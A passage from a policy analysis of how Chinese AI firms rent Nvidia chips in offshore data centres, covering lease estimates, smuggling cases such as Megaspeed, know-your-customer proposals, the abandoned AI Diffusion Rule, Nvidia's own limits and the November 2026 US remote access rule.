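| Moonshot | Not settled | Europe | At least 8,000 chips | Press report of talks |

A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the first four leases come to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the estimated million. Analysts infer the other nine tenths from buildings, power supplies and chip shipments. Of the four leases, only the Osaka cluster appears in a company's own filings.

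There is better evidence about a planned expansion that did not go ahead. On 19 November 2026 the US House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips into their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms had abroad, as ChinaTalk points out.

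These applications also show why the number of Chinese-owned data centres is a poor guide to computing power. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, according to iG, and opened the latest on 19 November 2026. But Alibaba is a covered company, so it needs a licence to install the best American chips in them.

### Why firms rent

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet supply enough computing power. The main domestic AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts 2026 output of the Ascend 910C at 300,000 to 600,000 and judges it slightly worse for training than the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Much of the production still used stockpiled processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made before the controls tightened.

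Estimates of Huawei's total output differ, but all of them are tiny compared with American supply. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would produce 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive assumptions. Even then, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would equal only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, has a lower estimate for 2026. It puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with about 6.89 million for American companies.

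Two developments could narrow the gap. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026, according to AI Central. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Epoch AI sees the main obstacle as a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. Extra processor capacity doesn't help much without enough of this memory.

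Demand is growing much faster than these improvements. A report by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected that China's AI computing power would rise 87.9 per cent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Inspur has a commercial interest in such forecasts, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly complained of limited access to compute.

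In January 2026 Washington began considering applications to sell H200s to Chinese firms, which in theory gave them another option. Sales stalled because the American licences required the chips to stay inside China, while the Chinese government told companies to restrict their Nvidia purchases to overseas operations. By April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, AI Central reports. The Chinese instruction gave companies a further reason to look abroad, and the ByteDance and Alibaba applications are in line with it.

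Black-market prices are hard to use as evidence because it is unclear what is being sold. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a "B300 rack". Indosat paid about $3.1 million each for racks holding 72 Blackwell chips, so if the black-market rack is that size, its price includes no premium. More probably, "rack" refers to a server with eight chips. Each chip would then cost about $350,000, around five times the roughly $69,000 implied by the value of the B200s that ByteDance uses in Malaysia.

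If the eight-chip reading is correct, renting is far cheaper than buying smuggled chips. At Datasection's Osaka price, a B200 costs about $27,000 a year to rent, so the price of one smuggled B300 would rent a B200, which is slightly weaker, for almost 13 years. The tenant also gets electricity, maintenance and a working network, which a smuggler doesn't supply.

### Training models or serving users?

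Nobody has published a breakdown of what Chinese firms use their rented chips for. Training is clearly one of the main uses for Alibaba and ByteDance, the two largest Chinese technology groups with offshore clusters. The Carnegie Endowment says that both firms "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their most advanced models. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a more cautious Financial Times account, in which only portions of the large training runs took place there. DeepSeek, by contrast, bought many Nvidia chips before the later export bans and, according to people with knowledge of its operations, has enough in China to keep training there.

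A rough upper limit on training comes from ChinaTalk's second April article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (the demand-side analysis), which estimates workloads instead of counting chips. It works as follows:

1. All Chinese inference, from chatbots to surveillance and recommendation systems, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. Working inference chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so the country needs 431,000 of them.
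3. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 per cent of the whole stock is at work at any moment, because other chips are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The result is close to the 2.7 million from the chip count, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible for the last step. That range alone gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

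Training takes 23 per cent of the compute in this model. If all Chinese training took place abroad, it would need 128,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the million rented. With the same generous allowance for idle chips, it would need 640,000, still less than two thirds of the total. Unless training needs have grown sharply since April, a good part of the rented capacity is probably serving users or sitting idle.

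Chinese firms also have reasons to run some inference at home. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI labs to use domestic chips for inference, while they consider allowing H200s for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Chinese law also requires much private data to stay in the country. Training therefore probably takes a larger share of rented compute than of Chinese compute as a whole, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Serving users abroad raises inference's share of rented compute, and TikTok alone has an enormous foreign audience.

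The balance is also likely to shift. An official at a Chinese government research centre has forecast that inference will take 85 per cent of the country's AI compute by 2030, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. A successful model can create this demand very quickly. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

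### Kimi K3 and the American review

Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials wanted to know which chips had trained it. The White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of accessing the same kind of hardware remotely through the party in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). No public evidence shows how much of K3's training took place on either set of chips.

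ChinaTalk reports that an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs cannot legally import these chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them. But such signs can identify at most the generation of chip, not who owned the hardware or which country it was in.

The two parts of the accusation also differed legally, since possessing smuggled chips was clearly a problem but renting from a Thai company was lawful as most firms then read the rules. Stanciuc writes that K3 showed Chinese firms could reach Blackwell chips entirely legally. That claim goes further than the facts support, because it assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips and rented them.

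A few days after the accusation, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI firms reach Nvidia hardware abroad. Bloomberg revealed the review on 7 August 2026, and Stanciuc summarises its report. Officials were listing countries whose black markets supply restricted chips to China, and separately, countries hosting such chips that Chinese firms use remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office, which normally looks for violations. The Commerce Department had shelved draft rules, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion.

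Until then, American officials may have had reasons not to restrict the rentals. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May that open cloud access let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American firms and left Washington the option of withdrawing access later. It also thought that BIS had not used its power to attach conditions to chip exports, probably because the bureau did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. The review suggests that a strong Chinese model made officials less sure of that judgement.

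### Renting, smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling brings chips into China in breach of American export law, so analysts estimate it separately from renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence and a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports cover nearly 300,000 of these. The median would be about a third of China's compute at that time, so smuggling may have supplied about as much compute as renting.

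The same region, and sometimes the same kind of company, can serve both the rental of chips to Chinese firms and the smuggling of chips to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. The route allegedly ran through a company in South-East Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants have not been convicted. Until someone checks whether the machines are still there, a company that buys chips to rent them out looks much like one that buys them to send on to China.

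Megaspeed International, the Singapore cloud company whose inspections were discussed in the previous section, bought Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. According to ChinaTalk, it has bought at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. At the price implied by ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, that would buy about 108,000 B200s, or nearly 250,000 H100-equivalents, though Megaspeed may have bought other models. It was also due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which later removed it from its sites there.

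Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided finance to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with ties to Megaspeed, according to Reuters reporting in the Hindustan Times. Two unnamed people also told Reuters that a former Megaspeed executive had business dealings and investment ties with Alibaba and Tencent. The financing would make sense if Alibaba expected to rent the machines, but it is not evidence that anyone shipped them to China.

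Investigators suspect that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and the Singaporean authorities are also investigating. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting any chips.

The case became more politically important in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after his ties to the former executive were disclosed. BIS issued its long-delayed remote access rule four days later. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, the new measures are meant to crack down on companies like Megaspeed.

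On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, to its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced hardware to unauthorised users or uses. This is a much lower standard than proof in court, and the criminal investigation has not yet established where Megaspeed's chips went.

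## What did customer checks and the AI Diffusion Rule do about renting?

Before November 2026 the US government tried twice to make rules that would have affected rented computing power, but no cloud provider ever had to comply with either. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers, but it seems never to have finished the rule. A year later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, days before exporters had to start following it. Nvidia later set its own limits for companies that rent out its chips.

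### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending this duty to companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, no American cloud provider had to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

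A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further and stopped Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a ban, partly because they thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. An exporter cannot take a chip back or decide what its owner does with it, but a cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off service at any time. They also expected a ban to drive Chinese developers to domestic chips or to other countries' clouds.

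Their scheme would apply above a threshold of total FLOP. They suggested initially setting it at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of models. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into FLOP. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours. At the chips' peak speed this is 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 40 per cent utilisation it is only 3 × 10²⁵. The bill gives only an upper limit on the work done, so a regulator would also have to specify what utilisation providers should assume.

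Most customers this large negotiate a contract in advance, so the provider could check them before signing. For customers who buy more time as they go, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach those two levels after about 64 and 103 days and the threshold itself after about 129. The provider would then cut off a customer that had not passed the checks.

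To pass the check, a company would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would compare these details with government registries and ask what the computing power was for. If the customer was renting the machines out to someone else, the provider would check that party too. It would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk include being on the Entity List, having money from an unclear source, and moving large amounts of data to or from a country of concern.

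Identifying a customer doesn't stop it from renting, so Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider could supply above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List. They did not propose extending this requirement to other Chinese companies. Under their scheme, a Chinese developer that was not on the list could go on renting thousands of chips, though the US government would know more about it.

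In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers in regulation. As well as keeping records and verifying identities, providers would protect models from theft and cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider could probably use billing records and basic hardware data to work out whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, a provider can't currently check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This is fairly good news for overseeing offshore renting, because an export-control agency most needs to know a job's size and type. They add that nobody has yet made these methods robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

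### Privacy, split accounts and foreign clouds

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim argue that checks don't require seeing that data, because the provider needs only the chip-hours and the layout of the cluster, which it knows from the order. This addresses worries about code and data, but it does less for the privacy of a customer's directors and owners, since the provider might have to keep their birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers.

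A customer could also divide a large project among several accounts. American banks faced a similar problem when they had to report transactions above $10,000 and some customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim want providers to look for single customers behind several accounts and to share information with each other, although competitors may need guidance or protection under antitrust law to do this. Frontier training is also harder to split because it usually needs one large cluster, but splitting it would become easier if distributed training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo work at that scale.

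Shell companies and resellers are a more immediate problem. In Datasection's case, a check that stopped at the direct customer would have recorded NowNaw Japan and not the large cloud provider behind it. Beneficial-ownership checks alone would not solve this, because a reseller's owners may have no connection with its customers. The host would have to trace the reseller's contracts as well as its shareholdings. Egan and Heim point out that very few companies rent on this scale, so government investigators could make spot checks.

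Any such system also depends on enforcement. American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

For offshore renting, the main objection to American customer checks is that customers may choose a foreign cloud instead. Egan and Heim accept that American checks alone could push customers towards countries with lighter rules. They propose agreements with allies and, as a last resort, threatening to withhold American chips. Heim and colleagues likewise say that their scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it. In 2023 American companies owned most of the world's large data centres, which made a domestic scheme look like a good start. Since then much of the Chinese demand has gone to hosts in Malaysia and Indonesia. Chip controls caused that move, not identity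 checks, but a purely American scheme would now miss many of the relevant contracts.

### The rule that BIS proposed in 2024

The first legal basis for American customer checks was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, to help catch hackers. The order's official text, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, published by the White House, describes foreign attackers' use of American "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for rented servers and storage. They could rent a server under a false name, use it, and quickly move to another. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

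President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended customer checks to AI training. Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the providers' foreign resellers would have to identify their own customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal published on 29 January. Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme and collect at least the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners well enough to form a reasonable belief about who they were. It would also have to specify when it would refuse or close an account because it couldn't verify the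 customer. BIS left out national identity numbers because it concluded from public comments that checking them would be too burdensome.

The AI reporting duty applied when a provider knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a model of the kind described in Biden's order. BIS left the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions later, which might include a compute threshold. The Secretary could restrict accounts because of malicious cyber activity, but the two orders required only a report for training. A Chinese developer with no link to hacking could therefore have kept its account.

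Whether a host had to do any of this depended on two definitions. A US provider was any US person offering the service, and BIS said explicitly that an American company's foreign subsidiary did not count. A foreign reseller was a foreign person that bought the service through an account with a US provider and resold it. A foreign-owned neocloud that buys its own chips fits neither definition, so the draft would not have required Datasection, a Japanese company, to find out whether Tencent was using its Osaka cluster. Even Oracle's site on Batam could have fallen outside the draft if a foreign subsidiary offered the service there. The chips' American origin made no difference because the draft regulated a service sold by Americans.

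Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, argued that BIS had no jurisdiction over non-US providers and that imposing reporting duties only on American clouds might encourage developers to use foreign ones instead. They advised BIS to proceed with the identity checks but delay the AI reporting until allies had similar rules. The advice was sensible because identity checks at American clouds help against hackers even if other countries don't adopt them, while a partial record of AI training could mislead the officials who rely on it.

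Industry comments were harsher. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on providers and on users who value their privacy. The technology policy think tank ITIF supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but expected the measures to be ineffective. Some commenters had similarly told BIS in 2021 that skilled attackers would get round identity checks.

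The proposal appears to have gone no further, even as the offshore rental market grew. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page on a regulation-tracking site, still listed no final rule. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI reporting duty. The identity checks rest on an order he issued in 2021, so a later administration could finish that part without starting again.

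### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The US may be unable to regulate a foreign neocloud's sales of services, but the neocloud still has to buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this need in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued a week before Biden left office. Under the rule, exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in any country unless an exception applied. Most of the new duties were to begin on 15 May 2025.

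BIS argued that every export of advanced chips, even to a reliable buyer in an allied country, carries some risk of theft or diversion. It again cited purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, a route that a worldwide licence requirement would close. It also wanted the largest clusters to be in low-risk countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the aim more broadly, calling it essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and to have the world's AI run on American systems.

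The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips under an exception, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It would also refuse covered companies wherever the chips were going, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The remaining countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, each had a default quota of 790 million TPP. A government that made security commitments to the United States could raise its quota by up to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

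The default quota equals about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, 22,000 B200s, or 14,600 B300s, so a country would reach its limit with fewer chips each time Nvidia released a faster model. BIS called the quotas "installed base" allocations and started counting on 1 January 2025, so they limited the total stock a country could build up rather than setting a yearly allowance.

The rule had a separate yearly allowance for small orders. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that exporters could send each final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, in any number of shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s. The allowance was meant more for universities and ordinary businesses than for frontier developers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about 17 months to perform the 3 × 10²⁵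 FLOP that 10,000 H100s can perform in 90 days.

Large operators could apply to become "validated end users", who did not need a licence for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that their chips would not count against the host country's quota. Companies from a specified list of countries could apply for universal approval. Companies from almost any country except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply for national approval, which came with their own allocation in the host country. Approved operators had to meet strict requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity.

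According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. This requirement affected renting because a Chinese tenant normally wants to take the weights back to China. BIS had written in 2009 that a cloud provider does not export the results its customer takes away, but ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that the Diffusion Rule came with a new list of warning signs for providers whose customers train large models. The National Law Review says the restrictions on models would have limited cloud services to China.

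They would have affected some of the models that Chinese companies were training more than others. The 90-day run on 10,000 B200s described earlier comes to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. A run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is well above it. But if a developer published a model's weights, as Alibaba often does, that model would have been outside the control however much compute its training used.

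### A Malaysian cluster under the quota

The table applies the rule's numbers to some of the offshore clusters from the previous section. It assumes the unnamed developer's chips were H100s and Indosat's were B200s.

| Cluster | Combined TPP | Multiple of the yearly allowance | Share of one country's default quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia (2,400 chips) | 38 million | 1.4 | 5 per cent |
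| INF Tech, Indonesia (2,304 chips) | 83 million | 3 | 10 per cent |
| ByteDance at Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (36,000 chips) | 1.3 billion | 48 | 164 per cent |
| Growth at sites in Johor and Batam, January to October 2026 (700,000 H100-equivalents) | 11.1 billion | 412 | 1,400 per cent |

The two smaller clusters would have needed licences, assuming the host received all the chips in one year, but would have fitted easily into the national quotas. The Aolani cluster would have exceeded Malaysia's quota even if the country had started with no advanced chips. If Malaysia had doubled its quota through security commitments, this one tenant would have used 82 per cent of the doubled quota.

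Aolani could instead have sought approval as an operator and received its own allocation. The owner of the chips had to make that application. BIS recognised that different companies might own the building, own the chips and use them, so an applicant that couldn't vouch for everything itself had to name the others involved in running the data centre. BIS would probably have asked about ByteDance at that point. The quotas didn't prohibit the lease, but an official who knew who the tenant was could have refused the application or attached conditions.

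The growth in Johor and Batam is harder to reconcile with the rule, because it equals 14 default quotas in only two countries. Approved operators could have built some of it, and Oracle, as an American company, would have been an obvious candidate on Batam. But most of the capacity is in Johor, at sites that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. Expansion on this scale could hardly have happened without deliberate approval from BIS.

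The rule would have done much less in Japan and Australia. Both were among the 18 exempt allies, so no quota would have limited Datasection's clusters in Osaka and Sydney. For those leases, it would still have been unclear whether chips that a host buys to serve a Chinese tenant are "for" that tenant. A quota also counts every chip in the same way, so a Malaysian bank buying several thousand B200s would have used up the same quota as a host serving ByteDance. The Diffusion Rule would therefore have restricted renting in Malaysia mainly by restricting large clusters there, whoever used them.

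### Why Washington dropped the rule

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS said the rule would burden American companies and demote dozens of friendly countries to a second tier.

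Nvidia had a commercial interest in the decision. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, praised the withdrawal, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. He argued that export controls should strengthen American platforms instead of driving developers to rivals. If a government can't buy enough American chips, it may build its data centres around Chinese ones, and local programmers will then write software for those.

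This worry is reasonable in the long term but was weaker as a forecast for the next few years. Huawei's output was tiny compared with Nvidia's, and China was short of chips itself, so countries that had reached their quotas would have had few other places to buy chips in large numbers. The diplomatic objection was stronger, because the rule treated most friendly countries as risks to deal with a problem that had appeared mainly in a few.

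Supporters of the rule can point out that Chinese companies expanded their training in South-East Asia during 2025, and that in 2026 the Johor and Batam sites grew far beyond what the default quotas would have allowed. The quotas would probably have greatly limited renting by Chinese companies. But they would also have placed a heavy burden on customers who had nothing to do with China, and a rule aimed at tenants could have avoided much of that burden.

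BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Both took 18 months. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the remote access rule of November 2026 removed the country tiers, the approved-operator programme and the control on model weights. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether the parts of the Diffusion Rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

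For those 18 months the main official advice on renting was BIS's guidance of May 2025. In it, BIS told suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. BIS also advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, the National Law Review reports. Egan and Heim had used the same figure in 2023 for a site that could power a large training run. By 2026 it was a low threshold, since Oracle's planned capacity on Batam alone was at least 120 megawatts.

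The guidance set no caps. A supplier that noticed a warning sign had to look into it, but could go ahead if it was satisfied that the tenant was an ordinary commercial developer. A supplier could easily reach that conclusion about a company like ByteDance, which runs video and shopping apps. Some suppliers may have become more cautious, and the risk of being put on the Entity List gave foreign hosts a reason to ask questions. But the guidance did not stop the largest customers, since Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia by the end of that year.

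### Nvidia's own limits

In November 2026 the press reported that Nvidia had begun to restrict renting by Chinese customers. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* summarises a Financial Times story in which five people with knowledge of the matter said that Nvidia required cloud providers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this to the news agency AFP. It said that American policy encourages every cloud "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to limit sales to Chinese customers.

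Nvidia seems never to have put the limit in writing. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, the company had been telling customers about it verbally since the summer, and a provider in Singapore expected it to hurt business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that the limit applied worldwide but only to new contracts, so existing leases could continue.

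Without a written text, outsiders can't tell whether the 51 per cent refers to revenue, chips or electricity, or whether it applies to each site or to the whole company. If it applies to the whole company, a provider could meet the target while one of its data centres served only Chinese tenants. A percentage also gives large hosts more room than small ones. A neocloud with 100,000 B200s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese developers, which is more than ByteDance's whole cluster at Aolani. A start-up that had bought its chips for one Chinese tenant would have to find other customers before signing another such contract.

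Downing also reports that Nvidia had cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half and was using a system called Fleet Intelligence to track chips. The shorter list may have been the stronger restriction, because a company that cannot buy chips has none to rent out. It also let Nvidia influence which hosts could expand, without any public standard or right of appeal.

Nvidia can refuse to supply a host in any country, which is more than BIS could have done under its 2024 draft. But it earns money from every chip it sells and can relax its unwritten policy at any time. Its measures also came late, after Chinese firms had rented the equivalent of about a million H100s. Tracking is more useful against smuggling than against renting, because it can show that a chip has left its data centre, but a rented chip stays in place wherever the tenant is.

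## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 change, and what does it leave out?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced this requirement. An interim final rule takes effect at once but can be revised after public comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Before then, Nvidia had limited this kind of renting only verbally. The new rule sets a numerical threshold and makes both suppliers and hosts responsible for staying within it.

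The rule took effect on the day it was published, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains. Shipments already on their way that day could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Some press reports gave the wrong starting date. The Straits Times wrote that the measures would come into effect 90 days after publication, apparently because BIS gave existing services 90 days to obtain a licence.

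### What needs a licence

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. It applies in every foreign country, and none of the usual licence exceptions is available.

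The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A host with 100,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese developer without a licence, while a host with 1,000 would need a licence to rent all of them to the same developer. WilmerHale says the count includes the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests that BIS would add together the chips rented by two Chinese tenants. Running a chatbot from a data centre in Malaysia counts in the same way as training a model there, because BIS wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models.

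BIS also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning separate sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so if a host used a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo to run one training job across several of its sites, BIS would count those sites together. Morrison Foerster suggests companies consider commenting on how BIS adds up capacity, among other points, and advises hosts with several sites to work out which of them BIS might treat as one.

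The rule can apply even when a covered company isn't the direct customer. The section refers to access "to or for" such a company, and BIS interprets "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, "for" includes renting computing power to a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. Read literally, the phrase could also cover an American developer that runs its model on rented machines in Japan and sells access to a company in Shanghai.

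### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s (at 15,832 TPP each), 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Five racks of 72 B200s would be enough, and Indosat bought 32 racks of that size for its Chinese tenant.

The formula for training compute gives the amount of work these H100s could do in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

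758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At that rate they would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five years to match the estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, and more than 50 years to match the one for Grok 4. No developer could train a frontier model in a reasonable time on the computing power that a covered company can rent at one site without a licence.

The B300 is harder to compare because the regulations rate a chip that handles several number formats by the format that gives the highest TPP. The H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits and at 8 bits. The B300's rating of 54,000 probably comes from 4-bit numbers, which would mean 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in that format. Its speed on 16-bit numbers may be no higher than the B200's. The table shows the effect, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

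| Chips just over the threshold | Number format and assumed speed | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 days |
| 334 B200s | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 385 days |
| 223 B300s | 16-bit, at the B200's speed | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 577 days |
| 223 B300s | 4-bit, at the speed implied by the TPP rating | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |

If the B300's 16-bit speed is as low as this, the threshold allows a tenant a third less conventional training power on B300s than on older chips. A tenant who could train entirely in 4-bit numbers would get four times as many operations from the same allowance as an H100 user training at 16 bits. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so developers can't use the format for every part of a training run, and counting 4-bit operations overstates the useful work. Even the highest figure in the table is less than a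 fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

The threshold is low for commercial purposes. At Datasection's Osaka price, renting 334 B200s costs about $9 million a year. The Osaka cluster is 15 times the threshold, INF Tech's in Indonesia about seven times, and the one Aolani Cloud planned for ByteDance 108 times. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power to a customer without needing a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Diffusion Rule counted every customer's chips, while the new threshold counts only access for covered companies.

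### Checking the customer's customers

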